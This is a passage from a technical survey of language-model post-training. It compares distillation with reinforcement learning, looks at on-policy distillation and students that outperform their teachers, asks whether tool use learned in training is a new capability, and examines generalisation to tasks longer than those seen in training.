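| Instruction-tuned version | 9.3 | 8.2 | 78.2 | 34.4 | 3,249 |
| Oat-Zero | 33.4 | 11.9 | 78.0 | 45.9 | not reported |
| Reinforcement learning, 46,000 problems | 21.1 | 17.5 | 85.7 | 46.9 | 2,175 |
| Fine-tuning on R1's solutions to them | 26.9 | 25.5 | 84.8 | 49.0 | 5,533 |

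When the problems were held fixed, the teacher's solutions raised scores by only 2 points more on average than a right-or-wrong signal did. The advantage was 8 points on AIME 2025, but there was none on MATH-500.

Comparing models by number of attempts ignores answer length. The model fine-tuned on R1's solutions wrote 3.6 times as many tokens per answer as the base model, which leaves room to try a method, check it and start again. The base model could make 3.6 attempts in the same number of tokens. If the share of unsolved problems shrinks as $k^{-0.3}$, with the exponent used earlier, those extra attempts would remove about a third of the base model's failures. Plotting pass@*k* against total tokens would show how much of the distilled model's lead remains at equal token counts.

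Overlap between training data and the tests looks like a smaller worry. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and the AIME 2025 exams were held in February, so the teacher could not have trained on those problems. The model fine-tuned on R1's solutions scored about the same on the 2024 and 2025 exams. The base model and Oat-Zero scored less than half as high on the 2025 exams as on the 2024 ones. That drop would happen if Qwen's pre-training data contained some of the 2024 problems, although the 2025 exams may also suit these models less.

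Ma and colleagues also asked the base model 1,000 questions eight times each and sorted the questions by the number of correct answers. Reinforcement learning did better on the easy and medium questions, while fine-tuning did better on those the base model got wrong all eight times. Fine-tuning also made the model fail some questions it had been able to solve. With more than eight attempts, the base model could probably have solved many of the questions it always got wrong. The comparison therefore shows that fine-tuning on demonstrations works better than reinforcement learning when the base model rarely succeeds, but leaves open whether it works when the base model cannot succeed at all.

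### Style, skill and the size of the dataset

Students seem to copy a teacher's manner more than its ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's outputs. Human raters liked the results, but in targeted tests the imitators had closed little of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training data did not cover well. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) found something similar in reasoning models. Students reproduced the length of their teachers' reasoning without the policy behind it, and needed about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer as the models they started from.

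*LIMO* (2025) fine-tuned a 32B Qwen model on 817 carefully chosen worked solutions and reported 57.1% on AIME 2024, far above what instruction-tuned models of that size usually reached. It seems implausible that 817 examples could teach competition mathematics, so the obvious reading is elicitation, meaning that the model already had most of the skill and learned to reason at length.

Dataset size helps to separate the two readings because it limits how much information a teacher can have passed on. The information a demonstration carries for the student is its surprisal under the student's predictions, measured in bits. If each of 817 solutions runs to 5,000 tokens and the student's perplexity on them is 1.2, each token carries log₂ 1.2, or about 0.26 bits, and the whole set carries roughly a million bits, or 130 kilobytes. That is very little compared with the size of a model with billions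 of parameters, but it is enough to describe many methods. A small dataset therefore makes elicitation more likely but does not prove it.

How the gain grows with the amount of training data is more informative. When training teaches facts, each example adds roughly one, and recall of unseen facts hardly improves. If training only elicits skills the model already has, the gain on new problems should come early and then level off, whereas if it teaches new skills, the gain should keep growing, especially on the kinds of problems that the new examples cover.

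The evidence on mathematics is mixed. Raghavendra and colleagues found that scores kept rising as a power law in the number of examples, which is consistent with teaching. Ma and colleagues found signs of a plateau. A model trained on 8,640 of R1's solutions and then with reinforcement learning averaged 50.8%, while one trained on all 46,000 before reinforcement learning averaged 50.7%. The reinforcement learning stages used different problems, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of solutions.

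A second test is whether the same demonstrations also help a weaker base model, as they should if the solutions contained the skill. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on them, and it averaged 13.2%, below the 20.5% of Meta's own instruction-tuned version. But its answers averaged 2,033 tokens on AIME 2024 and 2,032 on AIME 2025, which suggests that a limit of 2,048 cut most of them off before the final answer. This weakens the support that the low score gives to elicitation, the view that the demonstrations drew out skill Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had from seeing far more mathematics.

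The choice of teacher matters even when the dataset is tiny. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained students with under a billion parameters to summarise and classify articles, using 401 articles labelled by one of two 8B teachers. The reasoning teacher's student scored 18.7 points higher on summaries than the untrained model, while the ordinary teacher's student gained a statistically insignificant 0.6. The prompt was the same, so well-formatted examples alone cannot explain the difference. The students may still have been learning what a good summary includes, which is closer to a standard than to a skill.

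A better teacher doesn't reliably make a better student. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found that teachers with 671 and 235 billion parameters often produced weaker students than QwQ-32B did, and that solutions from a distant model family often worked badly. A student apparently learns most from solutions it could almost write itself.

### Demonstrations only where rewards fail

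If demonstrations matter most where a model never succeeds, a trainer can save them for those cases. Ma and colleagues based their method, ReLIFT, on this idea. It runs ordinary GRPO, which gets no update from a problem when every attempt fails. For each of these problems, ReLIFT looks up a solution from a stronger model, checks the final answer and stores the solution. Once enough solutions have accumulated, the model takes one fine-tuning step on them.

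Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ReLIFT averaged 52.6% across six tests using 8,640 demonstrations, compared with 46.9% for reinforcement learning alone and 49.0% for fine-tuning on all 46,000 demonstrations. The closest competing methods were within 2 points of ReLIFT, a small margin given that two of the tests have only 30 problems each. Fine-tuning alone did better than ReLIFT on AIME 2025 (25.5% against 22.9%).

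The control runs support the idea better than the final score does. Filling the store with easier problems lowered accuracy, as did fine-tuning at fixed intervals. Fine-tuning after every reinforcement learning step made training collapse. So the value of a demonstration depended on whether the model could already find a solution, which is consistent with the formula for $dp/dt$.

### Teaching on the student's own attempts

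A student trained only on finished solutions is never shown how to recover from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answer. The teacher then computes the probability of each possible next token at every position in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Whether the student can learn something it would never sample depends on how the loss is computed. The most common version checks only the token that the student wrote, and raises or lowers its probability according to the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. This estimates the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, where $p$ is the student and $q$ the teacher. A token that the student writes once in 10,000 visits to a context gets a direct signal only on that one visit. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language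 Models* (2026) describes an approximation that saves computation by comparing only the student's *k* most likely tokens.

The forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, uses the teacher's whole distribution. The push on the score of token $v$ is

$$q(v)-p(v)$$

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it one in a million, the push toward that token is almost 0.9, whether or not the student sampled it. This removes the sampling problem for the next token, but the student still has to reach the point in the text where the token is needed.

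*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) used the sampled-token version to distil Qwen3-8B into Qwen3 models of 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters, and tested them on three sets of mathematics problems. In all 27 combinations of student, training route and test, the student's single-attempt accuracy after training stayed below the share of problems it had solved at least once in 32 or 48 attempts before training. By itself, this is a weak test of whether the students learned to solve new problems, because a student could learn many and still fall short of that share. The breakdown by problem is more informative, because problems that a student had never solved before training made up between 23% and 60% of the tests but supplied at most an eighth of its gain.

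The clearest exception was the 4B student on AIME 2026. The student solved 40% of the problems at least once in 48 attempts before training and 70% afterwards. Its effective support widened at this budget, but 48 attempts are too few to rule out reweighting.

The students also failed to learn when to stop. In the mode where a model reasons at length before answering, the 0.6B student ended its reasoning in 58% of training responses during the first five steps and in 11% during the next five. The teacher could not correct this, because in responses that ran to the length limit, the teacher's probability of ending the reasoning was typically no more than about one in 10 million at any point. The student therefore learned nothing about stopping from those responses. The forward divergence would not have helped either, because the teacher gave almost no probability to stopping.

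### Students that pass their teachers

In *Beyond the Teacher*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) used the forward version on tasks that take many actions, including ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. A small Gemma student started at 16.5% success, rose to 82.8% during training, and ended at 73.7%. Its 31B teacher scored 68.9%. The peak is slightly inflated because the researchers identified it on the same 274 tasks they report, but its 14-point lead over the teacher is too large to be noise.

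In one episode, a Qwen student learned a necessary action from its teacher. The task was to heat an apple and put it on a side table, and the student had to go to the microwave first. Its probability of doing so rose from 0.000093, or about one in 11,000, before training to 0.87 after 15 updates. Reinforcement learning with eight attempts per task would almost never have sampled that action. Over the same period, the probability of the next action, heating the apple, fell from 0.82 to 0.58 because the teacher gave it a probability of only 0.076.

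That combination explains how a student can overtake a teacher and then lose its lead. Suppose a task needs two correct decisions and the teacher gets each right 83% of the time, for a success rate of 69%. The student gets the first right 99% of the time but the second only 10%, for a success rate of 10%. If training repairs the weak decision before it damages the strong one, the student briefly succeeds 0.99 × 0.83, or 82%, of the time. Further imitation lowers the first decision to 83% as well, which brings the student down to the teacher's 69%.

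Zhong and colleagues found that their two students, at their peaks, solved 57.4% of the tasks that their teachers usually failed, while the teachers solved 16.0% and 4.7% of those tasks. The students did better partly because of abilities they had before training. Distillation fixed the step that had blocked them from using those abilities, so the same run combined selection of existing abilities with transfer from the teacher.

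Other students have passed their teachers by smaller margins. *Beyond the Best Teacher* (2026) trained one student on four specialist teachers, and its average score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, was 8.3% higher in relative terms than the best teacher's. But the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts was slightly lower, 32.9% against 34.3%, so the student had become more reliable without solving a wider range of problems. In *A Stronger Teacher Within* (2026), students trained by teachers built from the same networks scored slightly higher than those teachers in most settings, for example 36.2 against 35.3 on mathematics. *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Step-wise Multi-Teacher Decoding* (2026) combined several teachers' reasoning step by step, and its 32B student beat each of them on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. That student also beat students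 trained on two small curated datasets, one of them LIMO's, with a larger lead on the harder 2025 exam. The content of the reasoning therefore still mattered, even for datasets of the kind that supposedly only elicit existing abilities.

Zhong and colleagues prevented the decline by also taking into account whether each attempt succeeded. In successful attempts, their method ignores the teacher on any action to which the student assigns a higher probability than the teacher does, and keeps the probability of those actions from falling too far. The student still learns from the teacher on all other actions. In all six combinations of two model families and three benchmarks, the final models beat the best intermediate checkpoint of ordinary distillation. They also beat their teachers by up to 20 points.

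## Is learning to use tools and new formats a new capability?

A distilled student stores what its teacher passed on in its own parameters, but a model that uses a search engine or a code interpreter gets help while it is answering and never has to store it. A higher score on a tool-use test can therefore combine three gains. The model may have learned the syntax of a call, so that the program running the tool can recognise it. The tool may have supplied information or computation that the model lacks. Or the model may have become better at judging when to call a tool, what to ask for, how to read the result and what to do after an error.

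Fixing syntax alone can raise a model's score a lot. If a base model writes a readable tool call in 1% of its attempts, and half of all readable calls lead to a correct answer, it scores 0.5%. Fine-tuning that only makes every call readable would raise the score to 50%.

### Tokens the base model has never used

Many developers mark the start of a tool call with a special token that they reserve for this purpose and that never occurs in the pre-training text. At every position, pre-training lowers the score of each wrong token in proportion to its current probability. This token is always wrong during pre-training, so its probability keeps falling.

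Suppose the probability of the tool-call token ends up at one in a billion. The base model makes no calls in any practical number of samples, so reinforcement learning has no calls to reward. Demonstrations can still raise the token's probability, which is one reason so many tool-training pipelines begin with supervised examples.

By the pass@k test, this would be a new capability. But the missing piece is only a piece of notation, and a developer can supply it without any training. In constrained decoding, the sampling program removes every token that the required format forbids and rescales the rest. If $A$ is the set of allowed tokens, the new probabilities are

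$$p'(v)=\frac{p(v)}{\sum_{u\in A}p(u)}\quad\text{for } v\in A,$$

and zero for all other tokens. When the format allows only one token, that token's probability becomes 1, even if it was one in a billion.

Constrained decoding cannot determine when a call is due. If the program allows either ordinary text or the start of a call, the special token's probability stays at about one in a billion. But a prompt can get the base model to signal a call by writing the word SEARCH and a query on a separate line, which a few lines of code can convert into the official format. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* proposes measuring complexity by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score. By that measure, this part of tool use adds almost no complexity. The same applies to Anthropic's syntax for calling tools, which Marks and colleagues gave as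 an example of something post-training has to teach.

A base model that assigns near-zero probability to a control token may still be able to use the tool, so a test of that ability first has to translate the format into one the base model can already produce.

### From a tool description to a reward

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained models to use a search engine without any supervised examples. One of their questions asks for the birthplace of the singer behind a perfume named Curious. The training pipeline has five steps:

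1. The prompt describes the tool. It tells the model to reason first, to put any query between a pair of search tags spelled out in the prompt, and to put the final answer between a pair of answer tags.
2. The model writes a call. Here it reasons that it has to identify the singer, and searches for "Curious fragrance information".
3. A program stops the model at the closing tag, runs the query on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and pastes the three best passages into the text.
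4. The model continues from there. The passages name Britney Spears, so it searches for her birthplace, finds McComb, Mississippi, looks up the town in a third search and answers. It may take at most four actions.
5. Another program compares the answer with the reference, and gives a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else.

Jin and colleagues trained a model with the same kind of reward but no search engine. It guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston.

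Other pipelines write the call as a small record with the tool's name and its arguments:

`{"name": "search", "arguments": {"query": "Curious fragrance information"}}`

*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) trains search agents in both styles. Current pipelines work at a larger scale. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tasks that draw on 1,107 tools, with about 62 available in each task. Some of these tasks are graded on the final state of the environment instead of an answer.

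The model writes only part of the text in such an attempt. If $a_t$ is what the model writes in turn $t$, $o_t$ is what the tool returns and $h_t$ is everything before that turn, the probability of the whole attempt $\tau$ is

$$\Pr(\tau\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid h_t)\,E(o_t\mid h_t,a_t)$$

Training changes the model $\pi$ but not the tool $E$, so Jin and colleagues leave the retrieved passages out of the training loss. When they included the passages, the average score of their 7B model fell from 43.1% to 34.3%.

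The factorisation also shows how tool use fits the selection account, since reweighting can act on whole attempts, including the tool outputs. A base model that would almost never give a certain answer from memory may be quite likely to give it with a search engine, and training may then do no more than favour the attempts in which it searched well. A trained model with tools should therefore be compared with the base model using the same tools.

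Function-calling benchmarks do not provide that baseline. The best known, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, gives a model tool descriptions and a request, then compares the call it writes with acceptable ones. Later versions added multi-turn conversations and check how the calls changed a simulated system. Its entries are mostly finished, post-trained models, so a high rank doesn't show how much of the skill came from post-training. Training rewards now use similar checks. According to *MATCH* (2026), some methods give a single right-or-wrong reward, while others add up credit for the tool's name, argument names and argument values. Partial credit gets training started sooner, but much of it is for correct syntax.

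### How much the tool itself contributes

The gain from outside help is the easiest of the three to measure, because a tester can turn a tool on or off without changing the model. In *ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025), the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 39.8% over five mathematics tests without a tool and 47.4% when it could run one program per answer. *R1-Code-Interpreter* (2025) reports 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o with text alone and 70.9% with the code interpreter OpenAI had trained it to use.

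*Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) describes such gains as an extension of the model's capability boundaries. This description fits the model and interpreter together. In the AIME problem with 40,401 candidate pairs, a model with an interpreter can write a short loop to find 117, avoiding the counting mistakes that lead to 118. The base model has the same advantage when given the interpreter, so post-training may contribute nothing to the extension.

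Jin and colleagues' results allow a rough split for search. The table shows exact-match accuracy in percent for two sizes of Qwen2.5, averaged over seven question-answering datasets.

| Set-up | Training | 7B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | none | 18.1 | 13.4 |
| Model prompted to search as it reasons | none | 20.6 | 25.5 |
| One automatic search on the question | none | 30.4 | 27.0 |
| Rewards, no search engine | reinforcement learning | 27.6 | 22.9 |
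| Rewards, model runs its own searches | reinforcement learning | 43.1 | 30.3 |

One automatic search adds 12.3 points to the 7B model's direct-answer score with no training, and training without a search engine adds 9.5. Together they would bring the model to 39.9%, which leaves about 3 points for anything it learned about searching. This estimate is rough because the two gains may not simply add, and the trained models started from the base model while the untrained rows use the instruction-tuned one. Some of the gain also comes from how the answers are worded. Prompting the 7B model to write out its reasoning lowered its score from 18.1% to 10.6%. The prompt is unlikely to have reduced what the model knew, so its answers probably stopped matching the reference word for word.

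Learned searching clearly helped on MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked look-ups, though the average obscures this. The same addition predicts a score of 11.0% on that set, but the trained 7B model scored 19.6%.

The 3B model seems to have learned much less. After training, it scored between 0 and 6 points above one automatic search on all seven sets, and on two multi-step sets, MuSiQue and Bamboogle, the difference was less than a point. We would expect these scores from a model that had learned to look up the question once and answer.

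### Examples for the format, rewards for the strategy?

*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), an early work on training models to use tools, fine-tuned a language model on tool calls it had generated itself. Given a few demonstrations for each tool, such as a calculator, a search engine and a calendar, the model inserted calls into ordinary text. The researchers kept the calls whose results made the next words easier to predict. The fine-tuned model called tools without being told when to, and was often competitive with much larger models on tasks it had seen no examples of. Prompting had elicited the call syntax before fine-tuning, and the filter selected for useful calls.

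It is now common to teach the format with supervised fine-tuning and the strategy with reinforcement learning. The best-known evidence is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), by Chu, Zhai and colleagues. In one task, a card game, the model combines four cards to reach a target, and the test changes the value of the face cards. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning tended to memorise the training rule, while those trained with reinforcement learning generalised to the new one. But they generalised only after some supervised fine-tuning had stabilised the output format. Tool-training recipes such as *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) and *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) follow the same plan.

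Models do not always need supervised examples to learn the format. Li and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the Qwen2.5-Math base models, with one line in the prompt asking for a mix of reasoning and programs. At the start, 40% of the answers contained code, and within 100 steps 80% did. Training selected a strategy the base model already used often, as expected from a model family that tends to reason in code. Jin and colleagues also did not need a reward for correct formatting. Their base models started training behind the instruction-tuned ones but reached about the same reward.

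Li and colleagues' 7B model solved 43.3% of AIME 2024, or 13 of 30 problems. The instruction-tuned model with the interpreter solved 8, and training without the interpreter did about 14 points worse than training with it. (Their reported average of 62.1% over five tests looks like an arithmetic slip, since the five scores average 56.1%. This cuts the lead over the instruction-tuned model from 14.7 points to 8.7.)

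Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the two-stage recipe on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in *ReTool*. They replaced the hand calculations in worked solutions with code and its output, fine-tuned the model on the edited solutions, and then rewarded it for correct answers.

| Version | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | not reported |
| Text-only fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 36.7 |
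| Fine-tuning on code examples, with interpreter | 40.9 | 34.5 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with interpreter | 67.0 | 49.3 |

The last step adds 26 points on the 2024 exam and 15 on the 2025 exam. The model had already learned the format and had the interpreter before this step, so neither syntax nor access to the tool explains the gain. The gain could come from better judgment about using code, better mathematics, or both, and testing the final model without its interpreter would help separate these explanations. The model also worked differently by the end, writing code in nearly 98% of its answers and giving answers that were 40% shorter.

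Feng and colleagues also describe an emergent skill. Their model called an undefined function, received the error message, and rewrote the program with the definition included, although its training data contained no explicit lessons in repairing code. Li and colleagues show a similar repair by a model whose training started from a base model. Both studies give examples but do not count such repairs before and after training. Error messages followed by corrected programs are common on programming forums, so the base model may well make such repairs whenever it sees the error, and the interpreter now always shows it the error.

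### When training teaches a model to stop calling

Reinforcement learning does not always make models use their tools more. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), it raised the number of working tool calls on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, from below one per attempt to about one. But *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that when rewarded only for accuracy, a model that could zoom into images or draw on them often skipped the tools and guessed.

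A short equation accounts for both. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, consider all the attempts a model might make at one question, and assume that training raises the probability of each in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. Let $I$ be the share of attempts that call a tool, $C$ the success rate of those attempts and $D$ the success rate of the others. Then

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=I(1-I)(C-D),\qquad \frac{dC}{dt}=C(1-C)$$

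Tool use grows only while it works better than answering directly. Writing a program is a good way to solve Countdown, but zooming in on an image may add little if the model can already see most of what it needs.

This process follows the same reweighting formula, with the training time $t$ in place of $1/\beta$. Suppose half the attempts call a tool, and 30% of those succeed, compared with 60% of the rest. As training goes on, only the successful attempts remain, and a third of them use the tool. The model now uses tools more successfully but less often, and it has gained no new behaviour.

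Hu and colleagues tested this by giving Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads images, a zoom tool and a code interpreter. They fine-tuned three copies on examples with different numbers of tool calls, then gave all three the same reinforcement learning. They tested each copy with and without the tools, which separates the tools' contribution from everything else. The table shows percentages before and after reinforcement learning.

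| Calls per example | Accuracy with tools | Accuracy without tools | Attempts that call a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.3 → 67.7 | 59.7 → 67.7 | 67.7 → 75.0 |
| 2 or 3 | 47.4 → 67.7 | 62.1 → 70.6 | 58.5 → 20.8 |
| 4 or more | 43.5 → 66.2 | 63.5 → 68.9 | 50.6 → 5.4 |

The copy in the last row gained 22.8 points with tools on and 5.4 points with tools off. The 17.4-point difference came from tools lowering its score less than before, mostly because the model stopped calling them. After training, none of the three copies did noticeably better with tools than without.

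*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from a different group than ReLIFT, reports a similar result with a single tool that crops and enlarges part of an image. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL, which had no earlier training on the tool, and Qwen3-VL, which had some, and tested 21 checkpoints of each with and without it. They attribute 30% of Qwen2.5-VL's change during training to the tool, and 22% of Qwen3-VL's. When they trained the models without any tool, tool-free accuracy ended at 64.4% for Qwen2.5-VL and 67.8% for Qwen3-VL, almost the same as after training with the tool (63.6% and 68.1%).

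The remaining failures show that the models had not fully learned when to call the tool or where to crop. Ma and colleagues looked at 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong without the tool, before and after training, and still got wrong with it. In 271 of them the model never called the tool. The researchers read 100 of these and judged that it should have called the tool in 82. If the sample is typical, missed calls make up about 60% of the 370 failures. In the other 99 cases, the model cropped the wrong region 52 times, and 37 times it had the right region in view but answered wrongly.

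Hu and colleagues had more success by changing the examples. From the set with four or more calls, they kept the 320 of 2,000 examples in which the model reasoned longest before each call, and trained on those for more passes. After the same reinforcement learning, tools raised the new version's accuracy by 1.18 points, whereas they had lowered the earlier version's by 2.66. Without tools, the two versions were about equally accurate. Another language model judged that the new version used the output of its programs correctly in 71.3% of cases on one test and 84.2% on another, compared with 41.9% and 58.5% for the earlier version. The new version was already ahead after fine-tuning, so the supervised examples taught part of the judgment that is usually credited to reinforcement learning.

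Even this gain is not all due to tool calls. On ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, having the tools available raised the new version's accuracy by 1.0 point, but it called a tool on only 0.6% of the questions, so the calls can explain at most 0.6 points. The rest must be noise or an effect of the tool descriptions in the prompt. Such descriptions can change accuracy substantially on their own. Before any training, Ma and colleagues showed their models the description of the crop tool but blocked its use, and accuracy fell by 5.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 13.0 for Qwen3-VL.

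### The base model with the same tools

Of the three gains, only better judgment is likely to remain when the trained model is compared with a well-prompted base model that has the same tools. Outside help gives neither model an advantage because both have it. Most of the gain in syntax also disappears, since two kinds of base model picked up a format from a prompt and a reward for correct answers. Judgment does seem to improve, based on the MuSiQue scores, the last step of Feng and colleagues' training and the better use of program output. But these are all single-attempt results, and a model that calls a tool at the right moment more often may only be choosing better among behaviors it already showed before training.

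Hardly anyone has run the comparison that would settle this.

| Study | Starting model | Starting model tested with the tools, before any training |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | base and instruction-tuned | instruction-tuned version only |
| Li and colleagues | base | instruction-tuned version only |
| Feng and colleagues | instruction-tuned | not stated whether the untrained model had the interpreter |
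| Ma and colleagues | instruction-tuned | yes |
| Hu and colleagues | instruction-tuned | only after supervised fine-tuning |

Jin and colleagues left out the prompted base model because base models fail to follow instructions. That is a reason to improve the prompt by adding a worked call on an unrelated question, and to use constrained decoding for the structure of the call. *R1-Code-Interpreter* includes a baseline with the interpreter and no fine-tuning, and concludes that the base model's abilities strongly affect the final result. *SAAS* (2026) builds a related comparison into training. For each question, it compares attempts with and without search to determine whether the current model needs to search, and penalises unnecessary searches.

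A full version of the control would also give the base model many attempts with the tools on and compare its pass@k with the trained model's. The importance-sampling estimate described earlier would supplement this with little extra compute. The tool's outputs have the same probability under both models, so they cancel, and we only have to score the text the models wrote.

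## Do trained models hold up on tasks longer than those they trained on?

A search agent trained with at most four actions per question may later get a task that needs forty. Most models do worse as tasks grow past their training length, and early attempts to fix this with fine-tuning failed. Newer methods have enabled some models to handle tasks far beyond that length, either by gradually lengthening the training problems or by dividing a long task into pieces of a familiar size.

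Researchers use "length" to mean the size of a problem (such as the number of digits in a sum), the amount of reasoning a model writes before it answers, or the duration of a task, measured in turns or in hours of human work. These do not always grow together. A question about a million-token document may need only a one-line answer, while multiplying only two ten-digit numbers by hand takes many lines. A two-sentence bug report can lead to hundreds of turns of debugging.

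### How small errors add up

Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the result. A task of $h$ steps then succeeds with probability $p^h$. The table compares a base model that gets 95% of steps right with a trained model that gets 99.5% right.

| Steps in the task | Base model, one attempt | Base model, 256 attempts | Trained model, one attempt |
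|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | almost 100% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 78% | 61% |
| 200 | 0.004% | 0.9% | 37% |
| 400 | 1 in 800 million | 1 in 3 million | 13% |

Training cut the error rate per step from 5% to 0.5%, but whether this gain looks like selection or a new ability depends on the length of the task. At 100 steps, it looks like selection, because the base model solves most tasks at least once in 256 attempts and the trained model does nearly as well in one. At 200 steps, the base model would almost always fail all 256 attempts, so a tester would report a new ability.

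A model succeeds half the time on tasks of $\ln 0.5/\ln p$ steps, where $p$ is its chance of completing each step correctly. This length is about 14 steps for the base model and 138 for the trained one. When errors are rare, it is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so a tenfold cut in errors makes it about ten times longer. Lowering the sampling temperature can have a similar effect without training, as in the earlier example with 200 decisions.

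Neither assumption holds for real tasks. A model may notice and fix a mistake, which helps on long tasks. Each step may also get harder as the task grows, because the model has more to keep track of.

### Why fine-tuning on short problems failed

Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Google's LaMDA models to say whether a string of bits contains an even or an odd number of ones. Reading from left to right and keeping a running answer solves this task at any length. The models trained on strings of 10 to 21 bits and were near perfect at those lengths, but they got rapidly worse on longer strings, which went up to 40 bits in the test. Model size made little difference between 244 million and 64 billion parameters.

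The models had apparently learned to count the ones and recall the answer for that count. In another run, every string had 30 bits and the training strings contained 10 to 20 ones. Accuracy was 100% inside that range and averaged no better than guessing outside it.

Two features of language models seemed likely to matter. The first was the lack of a scratchpad, where a model can write its intermediate steps. In this task, the scratchpad holds the running answer after each bit, so a long problem becomes one small step repeated many times. Anil and colleagues fine-tuned models on worked scratchpads, but the models still failed on longer strings. Even the early steps went wrong when the string was longer than any in training.

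The other was position encoding. A language model looks up earlier tokens with an operation called attention, which does not by itself register their order. Position encoding supplies the order by marking each token's place or the distance between tokens. A model trained only on short texts never encounters the codes for long distances. To test this explanation, Anil and colleagues padded the strings with dummy tokens, so that every distance the model needed had already come up in training. The padding helped, but large failures remained. Anil and colleagues attribute these mainly to distractors, the extra bits from which the model has to pick out the right one.

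Prompting worked better than fine-tuning. Anil and colleagues rewrote the bit problem as a story about people who flip a coin or leave it alone, and gave the 128-billion-parameter LaMDA a few short worked examples. Without fine-tuning, the model followed the same pattern for up to 20 people, with accuracy well above chance. Fine-tuning without examples in the prompt improved its results overall but worsened them on the longest problems. The pre-trained model therefore had a procedure that worked on longer problems, and this kind of post-training made it less likely to use that procedure.

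That result fits the selection account, but it did not hold on every task. Anil and colleagues ran the same comparison on short programs that set variables to true or false. The pre-trained model was weak at these, and putting worked examples in the prompt during fine-tuning did not meaningfully change how well it handled longer programs.

### Practising on slightly longer problems

A model that has mastered 16-digit sums can often do 17-digit sums without having trained on them. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) builds a training loop on this observation. The researchers trained a small network of 14 million parameters on 2 million correct sums of up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. The network then answered 50,000 sums with 17 digits. The researchers added those answers to the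 training data without checking them, trained for another 1,500 steps, and moved on to 18 digits. They also adapted the loop to other tasks.

| Task | Longest problems with correct answers supplied | Length reached | Accuracy there | Filter on the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, last digit first | 16 digits | 100 digits | near perfect | none |
| Copying or reversing a string | 10 digits | over 120 digits | near perfect | none |
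| Ordinary addition | 10 digits | 70 digits | over 98% | answer length |
| Multiplication | 5 by 5 digits | 9 by 9 digits | near perfect | answer length and majority vote |

Training a model on its own most likely answers sharpens what it already does at 17 digits, which is a form of selection. The gain at 18 digits comes instead from the model applying its procedure to a length it has not trained on. As the rounds went on, the model could handle more and more lengths beyond its latest training data, so Lee and colleagues could add several new lengths to the training data at once. This faster schedule cut the number of rounds needed for 10-by-10 multiplication from 41 to 19.

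When a model trains on its own answers without an answer key, a few wrong answers in one round can make the next round's answers worse until the process collapses. This happened with ordinary addition when Lee and colleagues removed the filter on the answers. Models trained on multiplication up to 5 by 5 digits got 31% of 5-by-6 problems right on average. They trained five such models from different random seeds and kept only the answers on which at least four agreed, and 93.3% of those were correct. Most of the wrong answers were too short because the model had skipped steps, so discarding unusually short answers also helped.

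In a maze task, a similar vote among three models extended the network's range from paths of 9 moves to paths of 30. The vote worked about as well as a program that checked each path, so agreement could replace an outside checker here.

Writing out the steps mattered more here than it had for Anil's models. When the networks had to multiply without writing intermediate results, they generalised poorly even to slightly larger problems, and the loop depends on that generalisation. The order of the digits also matters. Adding from the last digit requires only two digits and a carry at each step, but in ordinary order the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry that starts at the last digit, as in 4,999 + 5,001.

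The small networks have no position encoding, but the addition loop also works on models that do. Lee and colleagues ran it on Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, which kept their usual encoding. Both reached longer sums in fewer rounds than the small network, and the larger Llama did better than the smaller one.

### Chaining short problems together

The arithmetic networks learned one narrow procedure, whereas Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, tried to lengthen a general model's reasoning. They linked grade-school word problems from GSM8K so that each question uses the previous answer. In one chain, a babysitter earns $10. A wallet costs ten times that amount, and the girl saving for it is $5 short. The 5 then becomes the number of pages in each letter that a man writes to two friends twice a week, which makes 1,040 pages a year. The reward depends only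 on the final number.

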